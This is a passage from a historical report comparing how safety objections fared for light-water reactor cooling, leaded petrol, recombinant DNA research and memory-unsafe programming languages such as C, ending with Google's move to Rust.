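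The towers removed the cause of the objection at those plants, although many coastal plants continued to discharge warm water into the sea. The reactor itself hardly had to change. But people who had objected to the heat did not all go back to supporting nuclear power. Walker and Wellock think the dispute was vital in turning environmentalists, who had been ambivalent about the technology, into opponents. A dispute can therefore leave critics more ready to believe the next objection, even after the first has been answered.

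### Larger reactors and core cooling

The core of a large light-water reactor contains about 100 tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes. Fuel that has been in use keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A standard approximation by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives this decay heat, P, as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power, P₀:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

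Here t is the number of seconds since the reactor shut down, and T is the number of seconds it had been running. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. If it has run for a year, the formula gives about 190 megawatts of decay heat one second after shutdown, 32 megawatts after an hour and 14 megawatts after a day. Nobody can switch this heat off, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to put more water into the core within a minute or so.

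Engineers had known since the early days of nuclear power that a core might melt. They accepted the risk partly because they expected each plant's containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to keep the radioactive material in. Larger reactors weakened this argument because they produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In the mid-1960s the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advised the AEC, warned that molten fuel might melt through the floor of the building. An AEC task force reported in October 1967 that this was unlikely, but that containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed.

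American utilities ordered 51 nuclear units in 1966 and 1967, just as experts were reaching this conclusion. The plants' safety would depend heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested at close to full size.

The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for "loss-of-fluid test", but poor management, a design change and strict quality rules delayed it. Money was also short. Walker (1992) found in *Containing the Atom* that annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while the AEC put more into the fast breeder, its preferred reactor for the future. Government budget officials asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors it had judged safe. Manufacturers were unwilling to pay for much more research because they believed their designs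 had ample safety margins. The spread of light-water reactors had made testing the cooling system more important, but it had also given people a reason to think the tests unnecessary.

### The tests of 1970 and 1971

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core with electricity, let its water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The computer programs engineers used to model such accidents had not predicted this.

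The model's core was 9 inches (23 cm) long, compared with 144 inches (3.7 metres) in a power reactor. It also had only one coolant loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The experiments gave reason to distrust the calculation methods the AEC relied on to license plants, but because of these differences they didn't show that a real cooling system would fail. One of the scientists involved felt fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core, but added that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

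Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee were meanwhile testing the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers claimed that the tubes would not fail below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). At Oak Ridge they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They might also swell by more than 100%, which could stop water from flowing between them. The maximum swelling in the industry's experiments was 60%. The AEC ended its funding for the Oak Ridge experiments in June 1971.

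The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet while it decided what to do. Utilities and Congress wanted it to license plants faster, and it was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. It told its congressional oversight committee only after two members had heard about the problem on a visit to the test site. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page.

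On 19 June, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC announced interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules required that the metal around the fuel not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a loss of coolant. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure would miss the core. The critics wrote that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet these rules. Walker reports that some could do so only by running at lower power, and that two reactors in Florida were expected to cut theirs by 7 or 8%. In his view, the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons, though its regulatory staff believed the rules would keep plants safe until better data arrived.

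### The hearings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for a halt to new operating licences. Its two main investigators were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. Their criticism persuaded the board considering a licence for Indian Point 2, north of New York City, that the interim rules might be inadequate. The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972 to avoid having the same argument at every plant.

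Some of the most damaging testimony came from people who worked for the AEC or its laboratories. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* describes several of them.

- Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that assessed how safety systems performed, and his deputy Robert Colmar had objected before the interim rules came out that the computer programs were too uncertain to use as a basis for licensing. Colmar called the rules "a triumph of hope over reason". Rosen lost his job as branch head in January 1972 and became an adviser.
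- Norman Lauben belonged to the task force that had drafted the rules. He testified that changing one variable by 20%, which others considered within the uncertainty of measurement, could mean that an approved cooling system failed to prevent a meltdown.
- P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns.
- Curtis Haire, who managed the safety programme in Idaho, said that AEC headquarters had inhibited free discussion in his laboratory's reports because it did not want to answer public questions. He later lost that position, though officials denied that his testimony was the reason.

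Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, acknowledged that his office edited such reports and said they should contain facts, not speculation. He defended the interim rules but could not answer basic questions about the research behind them.

A count of public statements before the hearings would have shown little sign of these doubts. Ford said that he and his colleagues did not know at first that anyone inside the nuclear community agreed with them. The testimony fits MacKenzie's idea that the people who produce technical figures trust them less than the officials who use them do. It also supports Latour's view that dissent depends on resources, since the insiders spoke most freely once outsiders had won a public forum and the release of internal documents. However, Rittenhouse's 28 colleagues were not a random sample, and nobody surveyed the rest.

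In the autumn of 1972, before the hearings had finished, the AEC told local boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with licensing 17 plants. Its final rule, issued on 28 December 1973, lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and set stricter requirements for the calculations. Kendall had dismissed the staff's draft of these changes as largely "cosmetic" because the basic experiments were still missing, while most manufacturers had wanted weaker rules. The rule made the objection part of licensing, as a calculation every applicant had to perform, although nobody had yet answered it.

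### Alvin Weinberg

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955, had helped invent the pressurised-water reactor and had promoted nuclear power since the 1940s. During the hearings he wrote to the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He also complained that the AEC had not involved its laboratories closely enough in preparing the interim rules. When Shaw wanted certain employees gone, Weinberg protected their jobs by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control.

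Weinberg's superiors forced him out, and he left Oak Ridge at the end of 1973. In his memoirs he recalled that Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee, had told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. The dispute went beyond safety, because Weinberg also championed a reactor fuelled with molten salt, which competed with the breeder for money. He kept pressing his safety objection after he left, and in 1984 he and Irving Spiewak published an article in *Science* on reactors that would be inherently safe.

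Shaw lost his position too. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, Schlesinger's successor, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's division, and a few weeks later she got him to resign. Congress then split up the AEC, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began regulating reactors in 1975. The critics helped bring about this change of regulator, but they did not stop the plants.

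### Three Mile Island

LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed well below the temperature limit. Further tests led the NRC to conclude that the 1973 calculation methods were pessimistic, and in 1988 it allowed more realistic ones. Walker writes that the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved resolvable. Experiments had largely answered the narrow objection that steam would keep emergency water out of the core after a large pipe broke.

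Less than four months after that first test, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania with pressurised-water reactors. Cooling water escaped through the valve. The emergency system started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the flow. About half the core melted. The steel vessel around it held, and the containment building kept in nearly all of the dangerous radioactive material.

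The critics had been right that a reactor could lose its coolant and melt. But they had focused on large pipe breaks and on whether the emergency equipment would work. At Three Mile Island, coolant leaked through a small valve that had stuck open, and the fuel melted because operators turned down emergency cooling that was working. The molten fuel also did much less harm outside the plant than the critics had feared. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, had warned in writing that operators might shut off the emergency cooling too soon. The company had not passed this warning on to Three Mile Island before the accident.

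Afterwards the NRC required better instruments, control rooms and training. Utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. These changes addressed the causes of the accident, and the light-water reactor remained standard.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had six boiling-water reactors. The three that were running shut down as intended. A tsunami then flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and the reactors lost cooling. Three cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

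The main problem at Fukushima was a lack of electricity, whereas in the Idaho experiments steam blocked the cooling water. Still, the accident confirmed the task force's 1967 warning that containment could fail if emergency cooling did. Even if LOFT had resolved every question about broken pipes, the Fukushima plant would have been no safer from a flood.

The Fukushima accident also revived an objection to the reactors' containment. Five of the plant's six reactors had a compact type called Mark I, which limits pressure by condensing escaping steam in a pool of water. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, who had led the AEC's emergency-cooling task force, suggested that the agency discourage new designs of this kind. Joseph Hendrie, another senior official, replied that the idea was attractive, but that everyone in the field had accepted these designs and reversing the policy might end nuclear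 power. The AEC kept licensing them, and the NRC defended them in a 1978 review. Hendrie's reply is unusually direct evidence that officials set an objection aside partly because the design was already standard. A larger containment would probably have given the operators more time, but it might not have prevented the releases.

After Fukushima the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators and to install better instruments in their used-fuel pools. Owners of Mark I reactors and a related type also had to fit vents that would work during a severe accident. Some newer light-water reactors go further. The Westinghouse AP1000 stores water above the core so that gravity and natural circulation can cool the core for three days without electric pumps. The Russian-designed reactors at Tianwan in China have a "core catcher" beneath the vessel to hold molten fuel. In the late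 1960s AEC staff had asked for research on reactors that could withstand a meltdown, but Shaw had ignored them.

### Why the disputes ended differently

By the mid-2020s, light-water reactors made up about 85% of the world's operating power reactors and about 90% of their capacity. In Nuclear Engineering International, Lindberg argues that accidents have not led governments or utilities to push for other reactor types, and that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear power altogether. Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, fits this prediction. China has begun operating a gas-cooled reactor commercially, but such exceptions are rare.

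The dispute over warming rivers was easier to settle than the one over emergency cooling. Utilities could buy cooling towers from existing suppliers, and anyone could check with a thermometer whether the river was still getting warmer. Emergency cooling required years of costly experiments, which covered only the accidents that engineers had thought to test. The stakes also differed, since people will tolerate more doubt about harm to fish than about harm to a city. We can't tell from only two disputes which difference mattered most.

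The light-water reactor case refutes the claim that safety objections always fade once a design becomes standard. The core-cooling objection gained support after the bandwagon market of 1966 and 1967, partly because the standard design was still growing. But a single case can't show how often this happens, and nuclear power was unusual. People associated it with atomic bombs, and the same agency both promoted and regulated it. Its critics also had more than a year of public hearings and many internal memos to draw on, which critics of an ordinary industrial product would seldom get.

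The nuclear industry's defenders argue instead that operating experience has vindicated the design, since the catastrophe critics predicted in 1971 has not happened in the United States. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on public health. At Fukushima the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did, and air pollution from coal kills many more people than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity. Operators have also learned from each accident, and American reactors now produce more than 90% of the electricity they could if they ran at full power all year.

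This record is strong evidence against the worst forecasts but weaker evidence about the chance of another meltdown. Light-water plants have run for a total of very roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and two accidents have melted cores. That is one accident per 7,500 reactor-years, slightly worse than the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000. With only two accidents, one more would raise the rate by half. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2,000 to one in 60,000, so the plants may be several times better or worse than the benchmark. The average also combines early plants with ones that have had decades of improvements.

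## Leaded petrol, recombinant DNA and memory-unsafe software

Critics of light-water reactors kept objecting after the design became standard, but other objections have gone unheard for decades or faded within a few years. In the 1920s scientists warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public, but hardly anyone repeated the warning until the 1960s. In the 1970s biologists halted some of their own experiments with spliced genes for fear of creating a dangerous microbe, then resumed them under strict rules that were soon relaxed. Computer scientists complained early on about programming languages that let a program overwrite its own memory, but the industry began to replace them only once it had a practical substitute. Comparing these three cases can suggest why some objections fade and others lead to change.

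### The warnings about leaded petrol

An engine knocks when some of its fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of the compound tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol prevented knocking, for about a penny a gallon. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The next year GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, and left the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature.

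Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that in 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service about lead dust in busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

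GM then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the exhaust on animals, under a contract that required the bureau to submit its drafts to Ethyl for approval. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the study because he wanted an unbiased one. In October 1924, before the bureau had published anything, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within about a week. At least six others had already died at GM and DuPont plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. The bureau quickly released a report that called the danger to the public "seemingly remote".

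On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought both sides together in Washington. The industry's speakers argued that the dead workers had been careless, that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and that the country needed the fuel. The critics wanted the industry to prove that the fuel was safe. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that a company might control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control them across a whole country. A month earlier, Henderson had predicted in a speech to safety engineers that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

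Hamilton also said there were better ways to stop knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, found that GM's researchers knew of several, including blends of petrol with alcohol. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car running on such a blend to an engineers' meeting and praised the fuel, but in April 1925 he told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Price may have been a drawback of the alternatives. Midgley had put alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while Ford, a competitor of GM, gave a figure of 10 to 20 cents. The conference could have examined these figures, and the Surgeon General had intended it to discuss alternatives, but it ended after one day.

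Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. Within seven months the committee had studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It added that longer exposure or wider use might still reveal harm and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but the Public Health Service did not continue it.

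### Forty quiet years

By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. For about 40 years Ethyl and GM paid for nearly all research into its effects, much of it by Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist and Ethyl's medical director.

Kehoe's main argument relied on a faulty comparison. He measured lead in workers who handled tetraethyl lead and in other men at the same plant, whom he classed as unexposed. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics at the 1925 conference had objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a cleaner group in a farming village outside Mexico City, but the villagers' food and utensils also contained lead. Comparing two groups that have absorbed nearly the same amount of a poison will show almost no difference between them, however harmful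 the poison is.

Critics had other reasons to stay quiet. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it declared "entirely safe" for the public as a motor fuel. Some experts had never said in public what they believed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, told the 1925 conference that leaded petrol was safe. A week earlier he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead, but feared human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

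This objection was dormant. Nobody had refuted it, and makers had not changed the fuel. Those who had raised it were eventually forgotten too. Kovarik reports that when companies went to court over lead in 1974, none of the lawyers knew that the same dispute had happened in the 1920s. Ten years later the *New York Times* described a ban in Chicago as the first of its kind, although the paper had covered the earlier bans.

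### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He later compared modern lead levels with those in old ice and deep-sea sediment. In 1965 he published an article arguing that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, perhaps hundreds of times more. The levels Kehoe had called normal were typical of a contaminated population.

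Later figures support him. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate that blood contained 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre before industrialisation. In 1976 the average American child had 13.7 micrograms per decilitre, about 850 times as much.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, but he had other funding and kept his post. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate committee in the first serious federal inquiry into leaded petrol in 40 years.

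Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and later a co-author of the history cited above, measured the harm in children who seemed healthy. Blood tests show only recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 children. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests of intelligence and attention, scoring about five points lower on IQ.

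A parent would hardly notice a loss of five IQ points in one child, but the same loss across a whole population greatly changes how many people have very low or very high scores. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if everyone's score drops by five points, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points because of leaded petrol.

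Judging by the dates, these measurements did not end the use of leaded petrol. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, mainly to reduce smog. GM announced that it would meet the new limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so new cars would need unleaded petrol whether or not lead harmed anyone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a separate rule to protect health in December 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld it in March 1976, three years before Needleman's study appeared.

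Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the health rule in their first years at the EPA. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that they avoided relying on Patterson because his findings were hard to translate into a limit for petrol and they feared that the industry would attack him in court. They instead used evidence that children were swallowing lead in the dust near busy roads. The federal health department opposed them, partly because specialists in lead paint worried that petrol would draw attention away from paint. Few people at the EPA thought the rule could succeed, so colleagues left the pair alone.

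The health rule still reduced the lead in petrol for older cars, and it would have applied even if someone had invented a catalytic converter that tolerated lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50% and the average level in blood fell by 37%. The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood dropped from 77.8% in the late 1970s to 4.4% in the early 1990s. The United States completed its phase-out in the mid-1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Some small aircraft continued to burn leaded fuel.

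### A pause in genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain that escaped might carry tumour genes into people. Berg postponed the experiment.

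By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown a simple way to put foreign genes into bacteria, and many laboratories wanted to use it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

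About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They could not agree on how dangerous it was, because nobody had data. Lawyers warned them that they might be liable if someone was hurt. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its suspected danger, and to keep a few experiments off limits.

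The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the idea into rules in June 1976. The rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to sealed cabinets behind airlocks (P4). Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and one grade allowed no more than one in 100 million to survive. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain that needed chemicals not found in the gut and died in contact with bile.

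Some scientists thought this was not enough. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist, objected to any use of a bacterium that lives in people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none.

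### Why the rules relaxed

The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA in December 1978 and again in 1980, by which time the technique was standard in molecular biology. By 1982 the NIH had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest level of containment.

Part of the reason was evidence. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. In 1975 British researchers reported that when volunteers swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their guts within about a week. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that researchers were very unlikely to accidentally turn K-12 into a strain that could cause epidemics. The same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria can't remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to work in a bacterium.

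Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested one of the original fears. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of them. Some preparations with two joined copies did cause infections when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics emphasized this exception. The results appeared in March 1979, so they cannot have been the published basis for the changes of December 1978.

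The historian Susan Wright argues that the scientists also narrowed the question. The Falmouth meeting focused on epidemics, while critics had also worried about laboratory workers and about genes moving from K-12 into hardier bacteria. Biologists wanted to get on with their research and feared losing ground to other countries and to companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became a fierce opponent of the rules.

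Containment made the accident record harder to interpret, because if nobody fell ill, the bacteria may have been harmless or the airlocks may have worked. The record became more informative once most experiments moved to ordinary benches. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident. If a million comparable experiments cause no accidents, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about three per million. But that limit applies to the average rate across mostly harmless experiments, and it assumes that people would notice and report an accident.

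The NIH relaxed its rules more for harmless experiments than for dangerous ones. Researchers still need special approval to clone genes for the most potent toxins, or to give a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it. If habit had been the main reason for the change, the NIH would probably have relaxed the rules for both kinds alike. The difference suggests that the NIH relaxed the rules on K-12 mainly because of evidence, and that containment allowed the research to continue until the evidence arrived. Habit and ambition probably affected how quickly the rules changed, and how little attention people paid to hazards that the tests had not covered.

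Evidence about the K-12 strain of E. coli couldn't settle the broader objection that engineering might make a microbe more dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added one gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, and had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. In 2012 scientists agreed to another pause, this time on experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals.

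### Languages that trust the programmer

A programming language is memory-unsafe if it lets a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. The best-known example is C, which Dennis Ritchie created at Bell Labs in the early 1970s. Suppose a C program reserves eight characters for a user's name, followed by one that records whether the user is an administrator:

```
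struct { char name[8]; char admin; } user = {"", 0};
strcpy(user.name, typed);
```

The last line copies whatever the user typed into the space for the name, without checking whether it fits. "Robert" fits, but the ninth letter of "Elizabeth" usually lands in the next slot and replaces the 0 that meant "not an administrator", so the program treats Elizabeth as an administrator. An attacker can use the same kind of fault to take control of a machine. In a related fault, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when another part of the program may have stored something else there.

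A safe language would check the length first and stop before writing the ninth letter. In the 1960s, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare designed such checks into a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine. He said in his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, that his team had asked customers whether they wanted to turn the checks off to make their programs faster, and they all said no. Hoare was appalled that language designers had still not learned from this. In any respectable branch of engineering, he said, neglecting such precautions "would have long been against the law".

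The industry instead adopted C, which was fast, gave programmers direct control of the machine, and came with Unix, an operating system widely used in universities. C became the standard language for operating systems in the 1980s, and its successor, C++, was also memory-unsafe. The committee that wrote the 1989 C standard listed "Trust the programmer" among its principles.

In November 1988 the Morris worm infected roughly 6,000 computers, a large part of the internet at the time. It spread partly by sending a C program more text than the program had reserved space for. Experts treated such faults mainly as mistakes by individual programmers, to be prevented by training, code review and lists of forbidden commands. Companies also added defences that made the mistakes harder to exploit, such as placing data at unpredictable addresses. In this report's terms, they had absorbed the objection.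 A Standard Oil supervisor had shifted blame in a similar way, with far less excuse, when he said in 1924 that his poisoned workers had probably gone insane from working too hard.

Mistakes in C code can have serious consequences outside computing. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a memory error in Windows and led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

### Rust and the return of the objection

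Programmers already had safe languages, including Java, which came out in 1995. Most of these languages relied on a garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use. It uses extra memory and can interrupt other work at awkward moments, so engineers seldom considered it suitable for the core of an operating system.

Rust, whose first stable version Mozilla released in 2015, removed most of this drawback. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects a program that might use the data after its owner is gone. Rust also checks at run time that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. Programmers can switch off some of these protections where necessary, but they have to mark that code, so reviewers know where to look.

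The objection revived when the companies that used C and C++ most published figures on memory errors. In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that these errors had accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed each year since 2006. Google found the same share among serious faults in its Chrome browser. It was difficult to go on blaming individual carelessness when two of the best-funded engineering organisations in the world kept getting the same result after years of training and testing. The steady share doesn't prove that the defences had failed, however, because the code was growing and researchers were looking harder for faults.

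Google then began writing more of the new code for its Android phone software in Rust and other safe languages.

| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't fall just because other faults increased. Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. It had found that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, because people discover and fix them. It estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is steady, half of them disappear every 1.7 to 2.8 years, so making new code safe removes much of the problem.

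In November 2025 Google reported one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. With only one case, the true rate for Rust could be about five times higher, but the C and C++ rate would still be some 900 times as high. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, since attackers have had many more years to search the older code, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

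Governments took up the objection only after memory-safe languages had been shown to work. The US National Security Agency recommended them in 2022. In June 2025 it and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to adopt them gradually, starting with new code, because rewriting everything would be expensive and could introduce new faults. CISA had asked makers of existing products to publish, by the start of 2026, a plan for dealing with memory errors. None of this guidance is binding. Some C++ experts, including the language's creator, Bjarne Stroustrup, argue that better rules and tools could make C++ safe enough.

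### Whether resistance makes technology safer

In *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (2007), the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz draws on disputes in nineteenth-century France to argue that people who resist a technology often help to make it safe. In the 1820s Parisians objected to an enormous gas tank that they feared would blow up part of the city. The government allowed it but imposed strict technical requirements. After a series of steam boiler explosions, engineers inspected boilers every year and investigated each explosion in detail, which helped them write better rules.

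His clearest example is the countryside near Marseilles, where acid fumes from soda factories killed vines and olive trees. The authorities sided with the factories, so farmers and landowners sued. In the 1820s these suits made up about 10% of all civil cases in the courts of Marseilles and Aix, and major landowners could win as much as 80,000 francs. Awards that large made it worthwhile to trap the fumes. A manufacturer named Rougier passed them through tunnels about half a mile long in the chalk hills, and the tunnels had to be rebuilt every two years. The method lasted only as long as the neighbours were prepared to sue, and factories elsewhere carried on polluting.

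Leaded petrol only partly fits the thesis. The protests of 1924 and 1925 won a temporary halt to sales, a short study and a limit on the lead in each gallon that Ethyl readily accepted. After that, the protesters had no other way to make the company act. Resistance was more effective in the 1970s, when campaigners could use the Clean Air Act. In 1973 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order giving the EPA 30 days to decide about lead. But much of the credit belongs to people who were campaigning against smog and got rid of lead as a side effect.

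Recombinant DNA fits better, since critics' fears led directly to containment measures and the use of weakened bacteria. But most of those critics were the researchers themselves, who could change their own experiments without having to overcome opposition. If K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, was harmless all along, the precautions slowed work with it without making that work safer, although they may have prevented accidents in riskier experiments.

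Critics' resistance to C achieved very little for more than 30 years. Hoare had enormous prestige but no way to make unsafe languages costly for the companies that used them, and software licences usually protected those companies from lawsuits. Attackers had more influence. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, after worms had struck its customers the year before. Fressoz's claim that resistance makes a technology safer therefore needs a condition, which his Marseilles case already implies. Somebody must be able to make the danger expensive for the technology's makers.

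### What distinguished the three cases

| | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA | Memory-unsafe languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became standard | Mid-1930s | About 1980 | 1980s |
| Who controlled research | Mostly the industry until the 1960s | Publicly funded scientists who used the technique | Nobody: outsiders could test programs |
| Visibility of harm | Low without laboratory tests | No confirmed harm from K-12 | High, but blamed on individual mistakes |
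| Safer alternative | Alcohol blends at a disputed cost, later unleaded petrol | Weakened bacteria | Slower languages, later Rust |
| Fate of the objection | Dormant, then revived and answered | Largely answered for K-12 | Absorbed, then revived and partly answered |

Industry control of research best explains why the silence over lead lasted so long. Kehoe's mistake about comparison groups was simple, and critics had identified it in 1925, but nobody outside the industry had the money to do the study properly. Recombinant DNA researchers also had a conflict of interest, because they were judging the safety of their own work. But they worked in many competing laboratories, and any of them could have made a reputation by proving that K-12 was dangerous. Open research was not enough in the case of C, even though thousands of people found its faults.

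The visibility of harm matters mainly through what people take to be its cause. The refinery deaths were so visible that cities banned leaded petrol within weeks, but the industry persuaded officials that a factory told them nothing about a street. Failures in C were public for decades, and each one had its own culprit and its own repair. The pattern became hard to deny only when companies added the failures up. (Visibility also affects which warnings historians collect. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes the chapter by Needleman and Gee, acknowledges that most of its cases are warnings that people wrongly ignored.)

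An alternative helps only if it suits the people who choose the design. Alcohol blends could have replaced lead in the 1920s, but Ethyl's owners stood to make far more money from lead. Fifty years later GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, needed unleaded petrol to protect its catalytic converters. Google likewise adopted Rust when it saw a chance to stop repairing the same kind of fault over and over. In both cases the objection had been sound for decades before makers had their own reason to act on it.

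## Studies that count many warnings

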